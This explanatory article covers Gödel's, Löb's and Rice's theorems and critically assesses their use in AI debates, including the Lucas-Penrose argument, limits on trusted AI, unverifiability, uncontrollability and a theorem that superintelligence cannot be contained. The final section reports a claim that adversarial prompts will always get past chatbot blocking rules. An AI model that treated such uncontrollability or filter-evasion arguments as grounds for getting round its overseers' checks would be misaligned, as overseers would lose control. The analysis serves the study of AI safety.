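# Gödel's incompleteness theorems in arguments about AI alignment and verification

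## What do the incompleteness theorems say, and what do they leave open?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of proof. They defeated a hope, which the German mathematician David Hilbert had done much to promote, that one set of axioms could settle every question in mathematics and that elementary reasoning could show those axioms to be free of contradiction. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used the theorems to argue that no machine can match human reasoning, others that nobody can verify an AI system as safe, and others that an AI which reasons by proof cannot trust the successors it builds. Two later results, Löb's theorem and Rice's theorem, appear in the same arguments. All of these theorems have exact hypotheses, so their statements come first.

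### The two theorems

A formal theory is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a program can check. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, which has a few axioms for addition and multiplication and the principle of induction. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is much stronger, and nearly all ordinary mathematics can be formalized in it. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. It is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation.

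The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states both theorems for a consistent theory T whose axioms a program can list and which contains a certain amount of arithmetic. The first theorem states that T is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in its language is neither provable nor refutable in T. Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, is enough for the first theorem, and a theory on some other subject qualifies if those axioms translate into it. The second theorem states that T does not prove its own consistency. Its standard proof needs slightly more arithmetic, including some induction.

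The first theorem fails without any one of these hypotheses. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is complete. The set of all true sentences about whole numbers is consistent and complete, but no program can list axioms for it. If T has addition but no multiplication, it may be complete, like the theory Mojżesz Presburger studied in 1929.

Gödel's proof begins by giving every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, its own number, called its code. Statements about a set of axioms can then be turned into statements about numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) explains for lay readers. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" becomes a relation between numbers, and T can decide by calculation whether any given pair satisfies it. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in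 T". If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can verify the code of the actual proof.

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma. For any property that T can express, a mechanical recipe produces a sentence D such that T proves D equivalent to "the code of D has this property". With the property "T does not prove the sentence with this code", the recipe yields the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves

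G ↔ ¬□G.

G is true exactly when T does not prove it. The lemma guarantees only this match in truth value, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the description, often found in popular accounts, of G as a sentence that refers to itself.

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves □G. But T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it proves ¬□G too and is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and so G is true, because G is equivalent to there being no proof of G. A consistent T might still prove ¬G. It would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel had to assume a stronger property that does. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence that a consistent T can neither prove nor refute.

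The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside T. Let ⊥ be an outright falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of course notes, works through the derivation line by line from three facts about □:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

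T proves G → ¬□G, or equivalently G → (□G → ⊥). By facts 1 and 2, T proves □G → (□□G → □⊥). By fact 3, T also proves □G → □□G, so it proves □G → □⊥ and the contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, a proof of ¬□⊥ in T would yield a proof of G, which is impossible if T is consistent. John von Neumann heard Gödel mention the first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and had worked out the second for himself by 20 November, but Gödel had already sent it off for publication.

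The three facts restrict how one can write "T is consistent", so the second theorem depends on wording in a way that the first does not. Rosser used a modified notion of proof, in which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this notion gives exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, but T proves the consistency statement written with it.

The second incompleteness theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA) produces a theory that is still consistent, because PA cannot refute that axiom, but that proves a false statement, the axiom itself. Someone who relies on proofs to certify a system needs a theory that is sound, at least for the kind of sentence at issue.

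### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own soundness, in the sense of proving □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves ¬φ → ¬□φ.
2. Let T′ be T with ¬φ as an additional axiom. T′ proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ.
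3. T fails to prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent. A proof of φ in T would contradict the new axiom, and a contradiction in T′ would amount to a proof of φ in T by reductio. T itself can prove this equivalence.
4. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent, and by the second theorem T′ is inconsistent.
5. By step 3, T proves φ.

The short derivation in *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same argument but omits step 3. This leaves a gap, because ¬□φ is a statement about T and the second theorem has to apply to T′. The second theorem also follows from Löb's theorem. When φ is ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥ is the claim that T is consistent. If T proves this claim, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥.

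Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously, always eventually reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA also does not prove the sentence "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true", although anyone who trusts PA would readily accept it. The worry about AI systems that reason by proof and must approve their successors starts from this limitation.

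### Programs that judge programs

The halting problem is to find a program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether that program will ever stop when run on that input. Alan Turing proved, in a paper published in 1937, that no such program exists. If there were one, H, we could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text, then loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about this case and cannot be the program we assumed.

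The halting problem gives a second proof of incompleteness. If a sound theory whose axioms a program can list proved, for every program and input, either that the run halts or that it doesn't, a program could decide halting by searching the theory's proofs until it found one or the other. Turing showed that no program can decide halting, so for any such theory, some program runs forever on some input without the theory proving that it does.

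Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the point from halting to nearly every other question about program behaviour. It states that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no program can decide whether any given program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it, and what a program computes is its relation of inputs to outputs. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which is easy to check.

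Suppose, for instance, that a checker could recognise every program that computes squares. Given any program a and input i, we could write a new program t that takes a number n, first runs a on i, and then returns n × n. If a halts on i, t computes squares; otherwise, t never returns anything. Running the checker on t would therefore determine whether a halts on i, which no program can do in general. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property.

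Now take the property "returns 0 on every input" and this program:

```
def f(n):
    return 0
```

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has this property. We can still prove in one line that f has it, since the body of f is a single statement that returns 0 for every n. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but it doesn't determine how hard any particular program is to understand.

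One can still build a checker that is sound but not complete. A sound checker approves only programs that have the property, and a complete one approves every program that has it. Rice's theorem implies that a checker which always gives an answer cannot be both. A checker that approves f and rejects everything else is sound but nearly useless. More useful sound checkers exist, such as the type systems of many programming languages, which guarantee the absence of certain errors but also reject some programs that would have run without trouble. Another approach is to require a program's author to supply a proof of correctness with it. The checker then only has to check the proof, which is mechanical by the definition of a formal theory, and it rejects any program submitted without one.

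### Common misreadings

The word "undecidable" has two meanings. Quanta Magazine applies it to both the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and the halting problem. The continuum hypothesis is a single sentence that ZFC neither proves nor refutes. The halting problem is an infinite family of questions, and no program answers all of them. Inferring "nobody can prove this program safe" from "the safety of programs is undecidable" confuses the second meaning with the first.

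Unprovability is always relative to a theory, and a more common mistake is to overlook this and read the first theorem as revealing truths that nobody can ever prove. Any sentence that T does not prove is provable in some other theory, such as T with that sentence added as an axiom. Adding an axiom is trivial, and we need some reason to believe it. But Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove, is an ordinary theorem of ZFC.

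PA's consistency can also be proved outside PA. ZFC proves it, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a principle of induction along an ordering longer than that of the whole numbers, which PA cannot establish. A sceptic can then ask whether the theory used in the proof is consistent, and this regress has no end inside formal theories. Still, the second theorem is a smaller loss than it seems. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe it. The real loss was to Hilbert's plan to justify strong theories from a weak one that everyone accepts, because the weak theory cannot prove the consistency of a strong theory that contains it.

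Popular statements also tend to omit the hypothesis about arithmetic. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that no formal system of mathematics "can ever be complete". That is true of any candidate foundation for the whole of mathematics, which is what she has in mind, but not of formal theories in general. Presburger's arithmetic of addition is complete, and a program can decide every sentence in it. Alfred Tarski showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry and for the theory of real closed fields, which covers addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers. Although the reals include the whole numbers, Tarski's theory cannot define which reals are whole, so Gödel's coding cannot be carried out in it. A program can therefore settle any question about a machine that reduces to polynomial inequalities over the reals. Decision procedures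 can still be slow. In the worst case, any procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes time that grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

The theorems apply to formal theories, and a neural network is not one. It has weights and outputs but no axioms, and it may output a sentence on one occasion and its negation on the next, so it is not yet clear what calling it consistent would mean. One can attach a theory to a machine, for example by taking as axioms all the arithmetical sentences it will ever output. If that theory is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, it is incomplete. The philosopher J.R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose rely on such a link when they argue that minds surpass machines, but the link is a further premise that needs its own defence. A program also isn't tied to a single theory, since one that searches for proofs in PA can search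 in ZFC as well.

Finally, the halting problem and Rice's theorem concern all programs, with no bound on memory or running time. A deterministic machine with finitely many possible states either halts or repeats an earlier state and loops forever, so halting is decidable for any such machine. If a system always halts and accepts only finitely many inputs, one can in principle settle a question about its outputs by trying every input, but in practice there are often too many to try. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. For a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (the word fragments such models work on) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of inputs is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Testing them all would take far too long, but this is a practical limit, and a proof that uses the system's structure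 can sometimes avoid it, as the proof about f does for infinitely many inputs.

### Three questions for any use of the theorems

Gödel's and Löb's theorems require a definite, consistent theory with enough arithmetic and axioms that a program can list. Rice's theorem requires a property of what programs compute and an unrestricted class of programs. Anyone applying these theorems to a person, a network or a company has to say which theory or class of programs they mean.

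The first theorem guarantees that T can neither prove nor disprove some sentence, but that sentence need not be one anyone wants to prove. The one constructed in the theorem's proof has no interest outside logic. Logicians have found more natural examples, such as Goodstein's theorem, but showing that a given sentence is undecidable in T takes separate work, and nothing in the first theorem suggests that "this controller never opens both valves at once" is undecidable. The second theorem and Löb's theorem more often affect sentences that matter, because the sentences they show to be unprovable concern the theory's own consistency and soundness, which an agent reasoning about itself might want to prove.

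Not every purpose needs a method that works for all programs. An engineer who can choose which program to run may need a proof about only that one, and can discard any design for which a proof is hard to find. An inspector who must judge whatever programs other people submit is closer to the situation that Rice's theorem describes, unless the rules allow the inspector to reject a program because it lacks a proof.

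## Do the theorems put human reasoning beyond a machine's reach?

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas used Gödel's first theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind can. Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument, if it succeeds, shows that no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Most logicians think the argument fails, though they disagree about where.

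### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasons as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal theory F.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and it must be consistent.
3. By the first theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
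4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Turing pointed out in 1950 that a person could beat only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replies that one is enough, because he wants to show only that the mind differs from whichever machine someone proposes. Adding a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically has one that it never proves.

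The problem is in step 4, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, a person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection early on, and Lucas (2003) restates it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a lecture he first gave in 1990. "I can see that if F is consistent, then G is true" does not imply "if F is consistent, then I can see that G is true", and only the second claim would separate the person from the machine.

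Lucas answers that he doesn't have to detect the machine's consistency unaided, because he can take it as a premise from whoever proposed that machine as a model of the mind. An inconsistent machine would affirm anything and so is not a serious candidate, which means the proposer has to vouch for its consistency. If the proposer doesn't know whether it is consistent, Lucas would ask whether it will ever affirm G. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent, and if it is no, there is something the machine does not affirm, so it is consistent and G is true.

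But G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G, so a proposer who answers "no" has told the person that G is true. We could tell the machine the same thing. Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine, but the person has also received an extra premise. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system could learn from outside sources that it is consistent, without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if the system can establish its consistency from its own resources.

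Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people are fallible but withdraw contradictions when they notice them, and that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a machine that did the same. But the theorem applies only if a program can list the statements that the machine never withdraws. There may be no such program, since the machine may later withdraw a statement it now accepts.

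### Penrose's arguments

Penrose's basic claim is that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. If some sound theory F captures all human mathematical reasoning, people cannot use that reasoning to establish that F is sound. This does not rule out artificial intelligence, because people might reason according to F without being able to recognise it as sound.

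Penrose thinks this implausible. He argues that F would consist of axioms and rules, and that we would surely see that each axiom is true and each rule valid. Chalmers objects that F might correspond to a simulation of an entire brain. Axioms and rules with the same output would exist, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, concedes that such an algorithm is logically possible. He doubts that natural selection could have produced it, since our remote ancestors had no use for mathematics beyond the reach of standard set theory. That doubt may be reasonable, but it is a claim about evolution that Gödel's theorem does not support.

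The logician Solomon Feferman criticized Penrose's argument, although he agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) corrects a number of technical slips but says they do not affect Penrose's case. His main objection is to Penrose's account of how we know that a theory is sound, which is that we understand what the theory is about and see that its axioms are true. Feferman doubts that this works for set theory, where it is unclear that the axioms describe a definite collection of objects. He adds that logicians can also support a theory's consistency by reducing it to the consistency of a theory they have better reason to accept. Such a reduction is a proof that a machine can check.

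Feferman also quotes Gödel's own, more cautious conclusion from 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. Gödel's theorem does not determine which is true.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a further argument, which Penrose regards as the central one, and it does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician reasons: "Suppose that F captures all my methods of proof, or for short, that I am F. My methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement 'I am F'. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain that kind of reasoning. This is a contradiction, so I am not F."

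Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the claim "my methods are sound". He considers any reasoner that can do Peano arithmetic and express claims about its own beliefs, and writes B(φ) for "I believe φ". He assumes that B satisfies the three conditions that the second incompleteness theorem requires of □, and that the reasoner asserts its own consistency, ¬B(⊥). The proof of the second theorem, with B in place of □ and a sentence G that the reasoner can prove equivalent to ¬B(G), then shows that the reasoner contradicts itself. The derivation does not assume that a program produces the reasoner's beliefs, so Penrose cannot treat the contradiction as evidence that human reasoning is not computational.

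Penrose replies that self-trust is safe if the reasoner makes claims only of the form "this computation never halts". He imagines an oracle that affirms exactly the true sentences of this form. For such an oracle, Chalmers's G does not have the required form, so the oracle never has to judge it and can trust itself without contradiction. This is a good answer to the claim that self-trust is always contradictory, but it does not show that people resemble the oracle. When a program produces the beliefs, "the program never outputs G" is a claim that some computation never halts, so G has the required form and the contradiction returns. Penrose therefore still needs people to be certain of their own soundness in a way that no consistent machine can be. Mathematicians do trust their methods, but trust is weaker than certainty. Krajewski (2020), who argues against both Lucas and Penrose, holds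 that Gödel's theorems do support a related conclusion, that we cannot prove that we are consistent.

The argument also encouraged forecasts that now look wrong. Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the fictional one in his *Shadows of the Mind*, and he expected that searching questions would usually expose a machine's lack of understanding. Computers now converse fluently. In 2026, AI systems also proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it was wrong to infer from Gödel's theorems that machines would be poor mathematicians.

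A machine's proof of a famous conjecture does not refute Lucas's claim about what is possible in principle. He allowed from the start that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine has one truth it cannot produce. The proof shows that the conjecture follows from accepted axioms, but it provides no evidence about the Gödel sentence of a theory that matches everything the machine could ever output. Nobody has written down such a theory for a language model or a mathematician, so nobody can carry out the contest Lucas describes. For a familiar theory such as Peano arithmetic, people have no advantage, because a program can prove the theory's Gödel sentence in ZFC just as a person can.

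### A theorem about systems that never err

Two computer scientists, Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California, have proved a narrower result. They do not claim that people can see which systems are sound. They make it an assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider an AI system that either answers a question or says "don't know", and define three properties:

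- The system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of a task, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

They prove that no system can have all three. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan's version for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit the definitions better. Under the 2025 definition, a system counts as safe if it always says "don't know", or even if it gives correct instructions for making a weapon.

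The main proof is about deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always gives an answer and uses no randomness. Consider this program, which contains A and can look up its own text:

```
def contrary():
    if A(text_of_contrary) == "well-behaved":
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever and A is wrong. If A gives any other answer, the program halts immediately, so "not well-behaved" would be wrong too. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to conclude that the program halts.

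To cover systems that use randomness or may run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that takes two inputs, another program P and a purported record of A's run on P. If the record is valid and ends in "well-behaved", their program runs P on the same two inputs and alters the result. Otherwise it halts. If A is accurate, their program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly approved P. But if A approved their program, the program would call itself forever when given its own text and the record of that approval, and A would have been wrong.

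They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and a short proof shows this, assuming that A is accurate. A must answer "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. The objection that real computers are finite therefore does not apply to this version.

The person's proof depends on the premise "A never errs". Without it, the person can prove only "if A never errs, the program halts", and nothing prevents A from proving the same conditional. This leaves open what happens if we give A the premise too.

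If we build a new system, A′, and give it the premise that A never errs, A′ can correctly approve `contrary`, because `contrary` consults A, not A′. Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate this and reply that one can write a new program that consults A′. Suppose instead we give A the premise that A itself, with this premise included, never errs. A can then follow the person's proof to the end. But if it answers "well-behaved", the program loops, so the answer is wrong and the premise was false. To remain accurate, A must withhold the answer that its own valid argument supports. Similarly, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal theory cannot prove its own soundness.

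The person has the advantage here because `contrary` consults A and not the person. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof. The same construction also works on a human. A program could ask Alice whether it will halt, then loop forever if she says yes and halt if she gives any other answer. If Alice always replies and never errs, she cannot say yes, but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program halts, so by the same standard Alice does not reason at a human level.

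That standard is very strict, because a system fails if a person can solve even one instance that it cannot, including a program written around the system's own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Oddly, the definition can also make A's status depend on whether anyone assumes that A is accurate. If nobody does, nobody has the short proof, and A may still qualify as a human-level reasoner. Once somebody does, A no longer qualifies, although nothing about it has changed.

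### Confidence without proof

People have reasons to trust Peano arithmetic besides a proof of its consistency. They understand the axioms, and no one has derived a contradiction in more than a century of use. Lucas argues that informal reasons like these entitle a mind to assert its own consistency, and that a machine has no counterpart to them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does have one. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it runs.

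They present the probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover also outputs more consequences of a theory T. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

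On any given day, many sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values, depending on which sentences are true. A trader exploits the market if the lowest possible value never falls below some fixed level while the highest grows without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices. This resembles testing whether gamblers can find bets against a bookmaker that are sure not to lose, except that here the gamblers have limited computing power and the bookmaker has unlimited time to learn.

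Let C(n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols", where f is any function a program can compute, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, every C(n) is true, and the theorem prover will eventually confirm each one by checking all the shorter proofs. Suppose the price of C(n) on day n kept dropping below 95 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the sentence, collect the dollar and buy again the next time the price dropped. It would risk less than a dollar at a time and gain at least five cents on every purchase, without end. The criterion rules this out, so the price of C(n) on day n must approach $1. The reasoner becomes nearly certain that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, even as that limit grows, long before anyone could complete the check.

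If T is sound, however, it neither proves nor refutes the full consistency statement, "T has no proof of a contradiction of any length". Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of this sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1, so the reasoner never becomes certain of it. This does not violate the second incompleteness theorem, which limits what T can prove, not what price a reasoner may set. The reasoner's confidence falls short of the certainty that Penrose's argument requires, but it is much closer to the confidence that mathematicians actually have.

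Logical inductors can also handle sentences designed to contradict them. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying if the prices of these sentences stayed clearly below 50 cents, because the sentences would be true, and by selling if the prices stayed clearly above. The prices therefore converge to 50 cents. Another theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan uses a stricter test, which requires a system's stated probability to be within 0.25 of the true one for every program. They show that a system that always halts and passes this test must abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. A price of 50 cents for a sentence that is definitely true or definitely false would fail such a test. The logical induction criterion allows it because no efficient trader can make unlimited money from the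 error.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It simulates a growing list of traders, pools them into a single firm with a limited budget for each, and searches every day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open sentences turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices, but finding them by brute force means checking an enormous number of possible prices and combinations of truth values. The guarantees also concern only the long run, and put no useful limit on how many days the reasoner needs before its price for a particular sentence is reliable.

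## Do the theorems show that AI cannot be verified safe?

### An endless series of verifiers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can verify an AI system with complete certainty. A verifier is a person or program that checks whether a proof, a program or an AI system has a stated property. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he points out that any verifier may contain a mistake, so a second verifier would have to check it, a third would have to check the second, and so on without end. Since an AI system can be a verifier, he concludes that AI is unverifiable too. He cites Gödel and Rice only as additional obstacles, alongside others such as hardware failures and proofs of exponential length.

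The same argument applies to long division and bridge design. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can keep raising confidence, and expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". Brcic and Yampolskiy's later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), likewise concludes that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, a conclusion that leaves room for a guarantee strong enough to act on.

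Assurance is easier to get when we have to trust less. A program that searches for proofs can be enormous and unreliable, because a separate and much smaller program can check every step of what it finds. In HOL Light, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, the core that does the checking is about 400 lines long. A person can read all of it, and other people can write their own checkers in other languages. If three checkers each had one chance in a thousand of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it one time in a billion. Real checkers may share mistakes, so this figure is optimistic. In a series of verifiers, each can be much simpler than the thing it checks, and the last can be simple enough for a person to inspect.

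Gödel's second theorem does affect this process when a proof checker is used to verify itself. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light, the checker he wrote, to verify a model of its own core. HOL Light could not prove its full logic consistent, so he proved a slightly weaker logic consistent, then added an axiom to prove the consistency of the full one. Anyone who doubts the extra axiom can still doubt the result. But faults in a checker are more likely to be ordinary programming errors, and his proof addresses those that appear in the model.

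### Can a program improve itself?

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys possible limits on software that rewrites itself to become more capable. One argument for such a limit is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve problem X, but then changes its own code and can. The change could count as part of R's way of solving X, which contradicts the assumption that R cannot solve X.

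This argument rests on a confusion between what a program can solve now and what it could solve later. If "R cannot solve X" describes R in its present form, a later version can solve X without contradiction. A chess program may lose to a grandmaster today and win after a month of practice against itself. If the phrase means that R will never solve X, even by rewriting itself, then the proof assumes its own conclusion, that such self-improvement is impossible.

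A program with unlimited time and no outside information cannot gain the ability to compute anything new by writing a successor, because it could have simulated that successor from the start. But the argument does not rule out a successor that solves in an hour what used to take a year, which would be a real improvement.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, arguing that no test can determine whether arbitrary rewritten code is intelligent. He acknowledges that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this problem, and he leaves open whether recursive self-improvement is possible.

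His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* collects arguments from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It cites Gödel's 1931 paper and a theorem about containing superintelligence, among many other works. In their table, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the uncontrollability result as not rigorously proved and as holding under "degenerate conditions".

### Containment and the halting problem

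The containment theorem comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose that a program called Harm can always determine whether running a given program on given data would harm people. For any program T and input I, they then construct this program:

```
def halt_harm():
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

Program T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, so `halt_harm` harms people exactly when T halts on input I. A procedure Harm that could always decide whether a program harms people would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

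The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the machine being intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues assume only that a superintelligent machine can run any program and perform at least one harmful action. A laptop that controls an industrial saw meets both conditions. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proving them safe and are confident, for practical purposes, that these are not the troublesome cases.

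Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment is also demanding, because the guard has to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocks every program not proven harmless needs no Harm program, although it will block some harmless programs too. They reply that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. But some programs in Turing-complete languages are easy to verify, such as a one-line function that always returns 0.

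In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability result and recommend building only systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, a "judge" program could in principle check its output for each of the 2^L possible inputs. That would take far too long, so they suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. An AI agent, which calls a model in a loop, might never halt, but a counter can force it to stop after a set number of steps.

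Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. Take any program M and define g(n) to be 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The function g halts on every input, and it always returns 0 exactly when M never halts. No program can decide for every M whether M halts, so none can decide for every such g whether it always returns 0. For guaranteed halting to make these properties decidable, the number of possible inputs must also be finite, as it is for their networks. They are more careful about alignment itself, and say that halting makes it decidable but does not ensure it or make it computationally easy to check.

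Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. He concedes that exhaustive search can settle a question about any single finite system. To be sure of an AI that keeps changing, he argues, we need a guarantee for every finite configuration it might adopt. Here he applies a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a piece of hardware and its states.)

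Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, but particular sentences can still have proofs. For example, we can prove by induction, for all sizes at once, that every non-empty finite set of numbers has a largest member. An engineer can look for a similar proof about a family of machines.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether a safety property will survive the next change. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, but this does not follow. Suppose a program returns 0 on every input and each update adds 2 to its output. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short induction proves that every version returns an even number. The update rule may cause other programs to lose the property, as his theorem requires, without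 affecting the proof about this one.

### Two proofs that miss their target

Two other recent papers rely on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

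Gregory Chaitin used this idea in 1974 to prove a form of incompleteness. His argument uses a program that searches the proofs of a sound theory T until it finds one of a statement "K(x) > n", and then outputs x. Only the number n varies in the program's text. For example, the fixed part might take 10,000 bits, and n might be one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would output a string that T had proved to need more than a million, so T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore proves no statement of this form once n is large enough, even though infinitely many are true.

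In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this to the rules that chatbots use to block dangerous requests. He considers a checker that receives a claim about blocked prompts and a purported proof of that claim. He shows that for any such checker, some true claim has no proof that the checker accepts, and he concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any set of rules.

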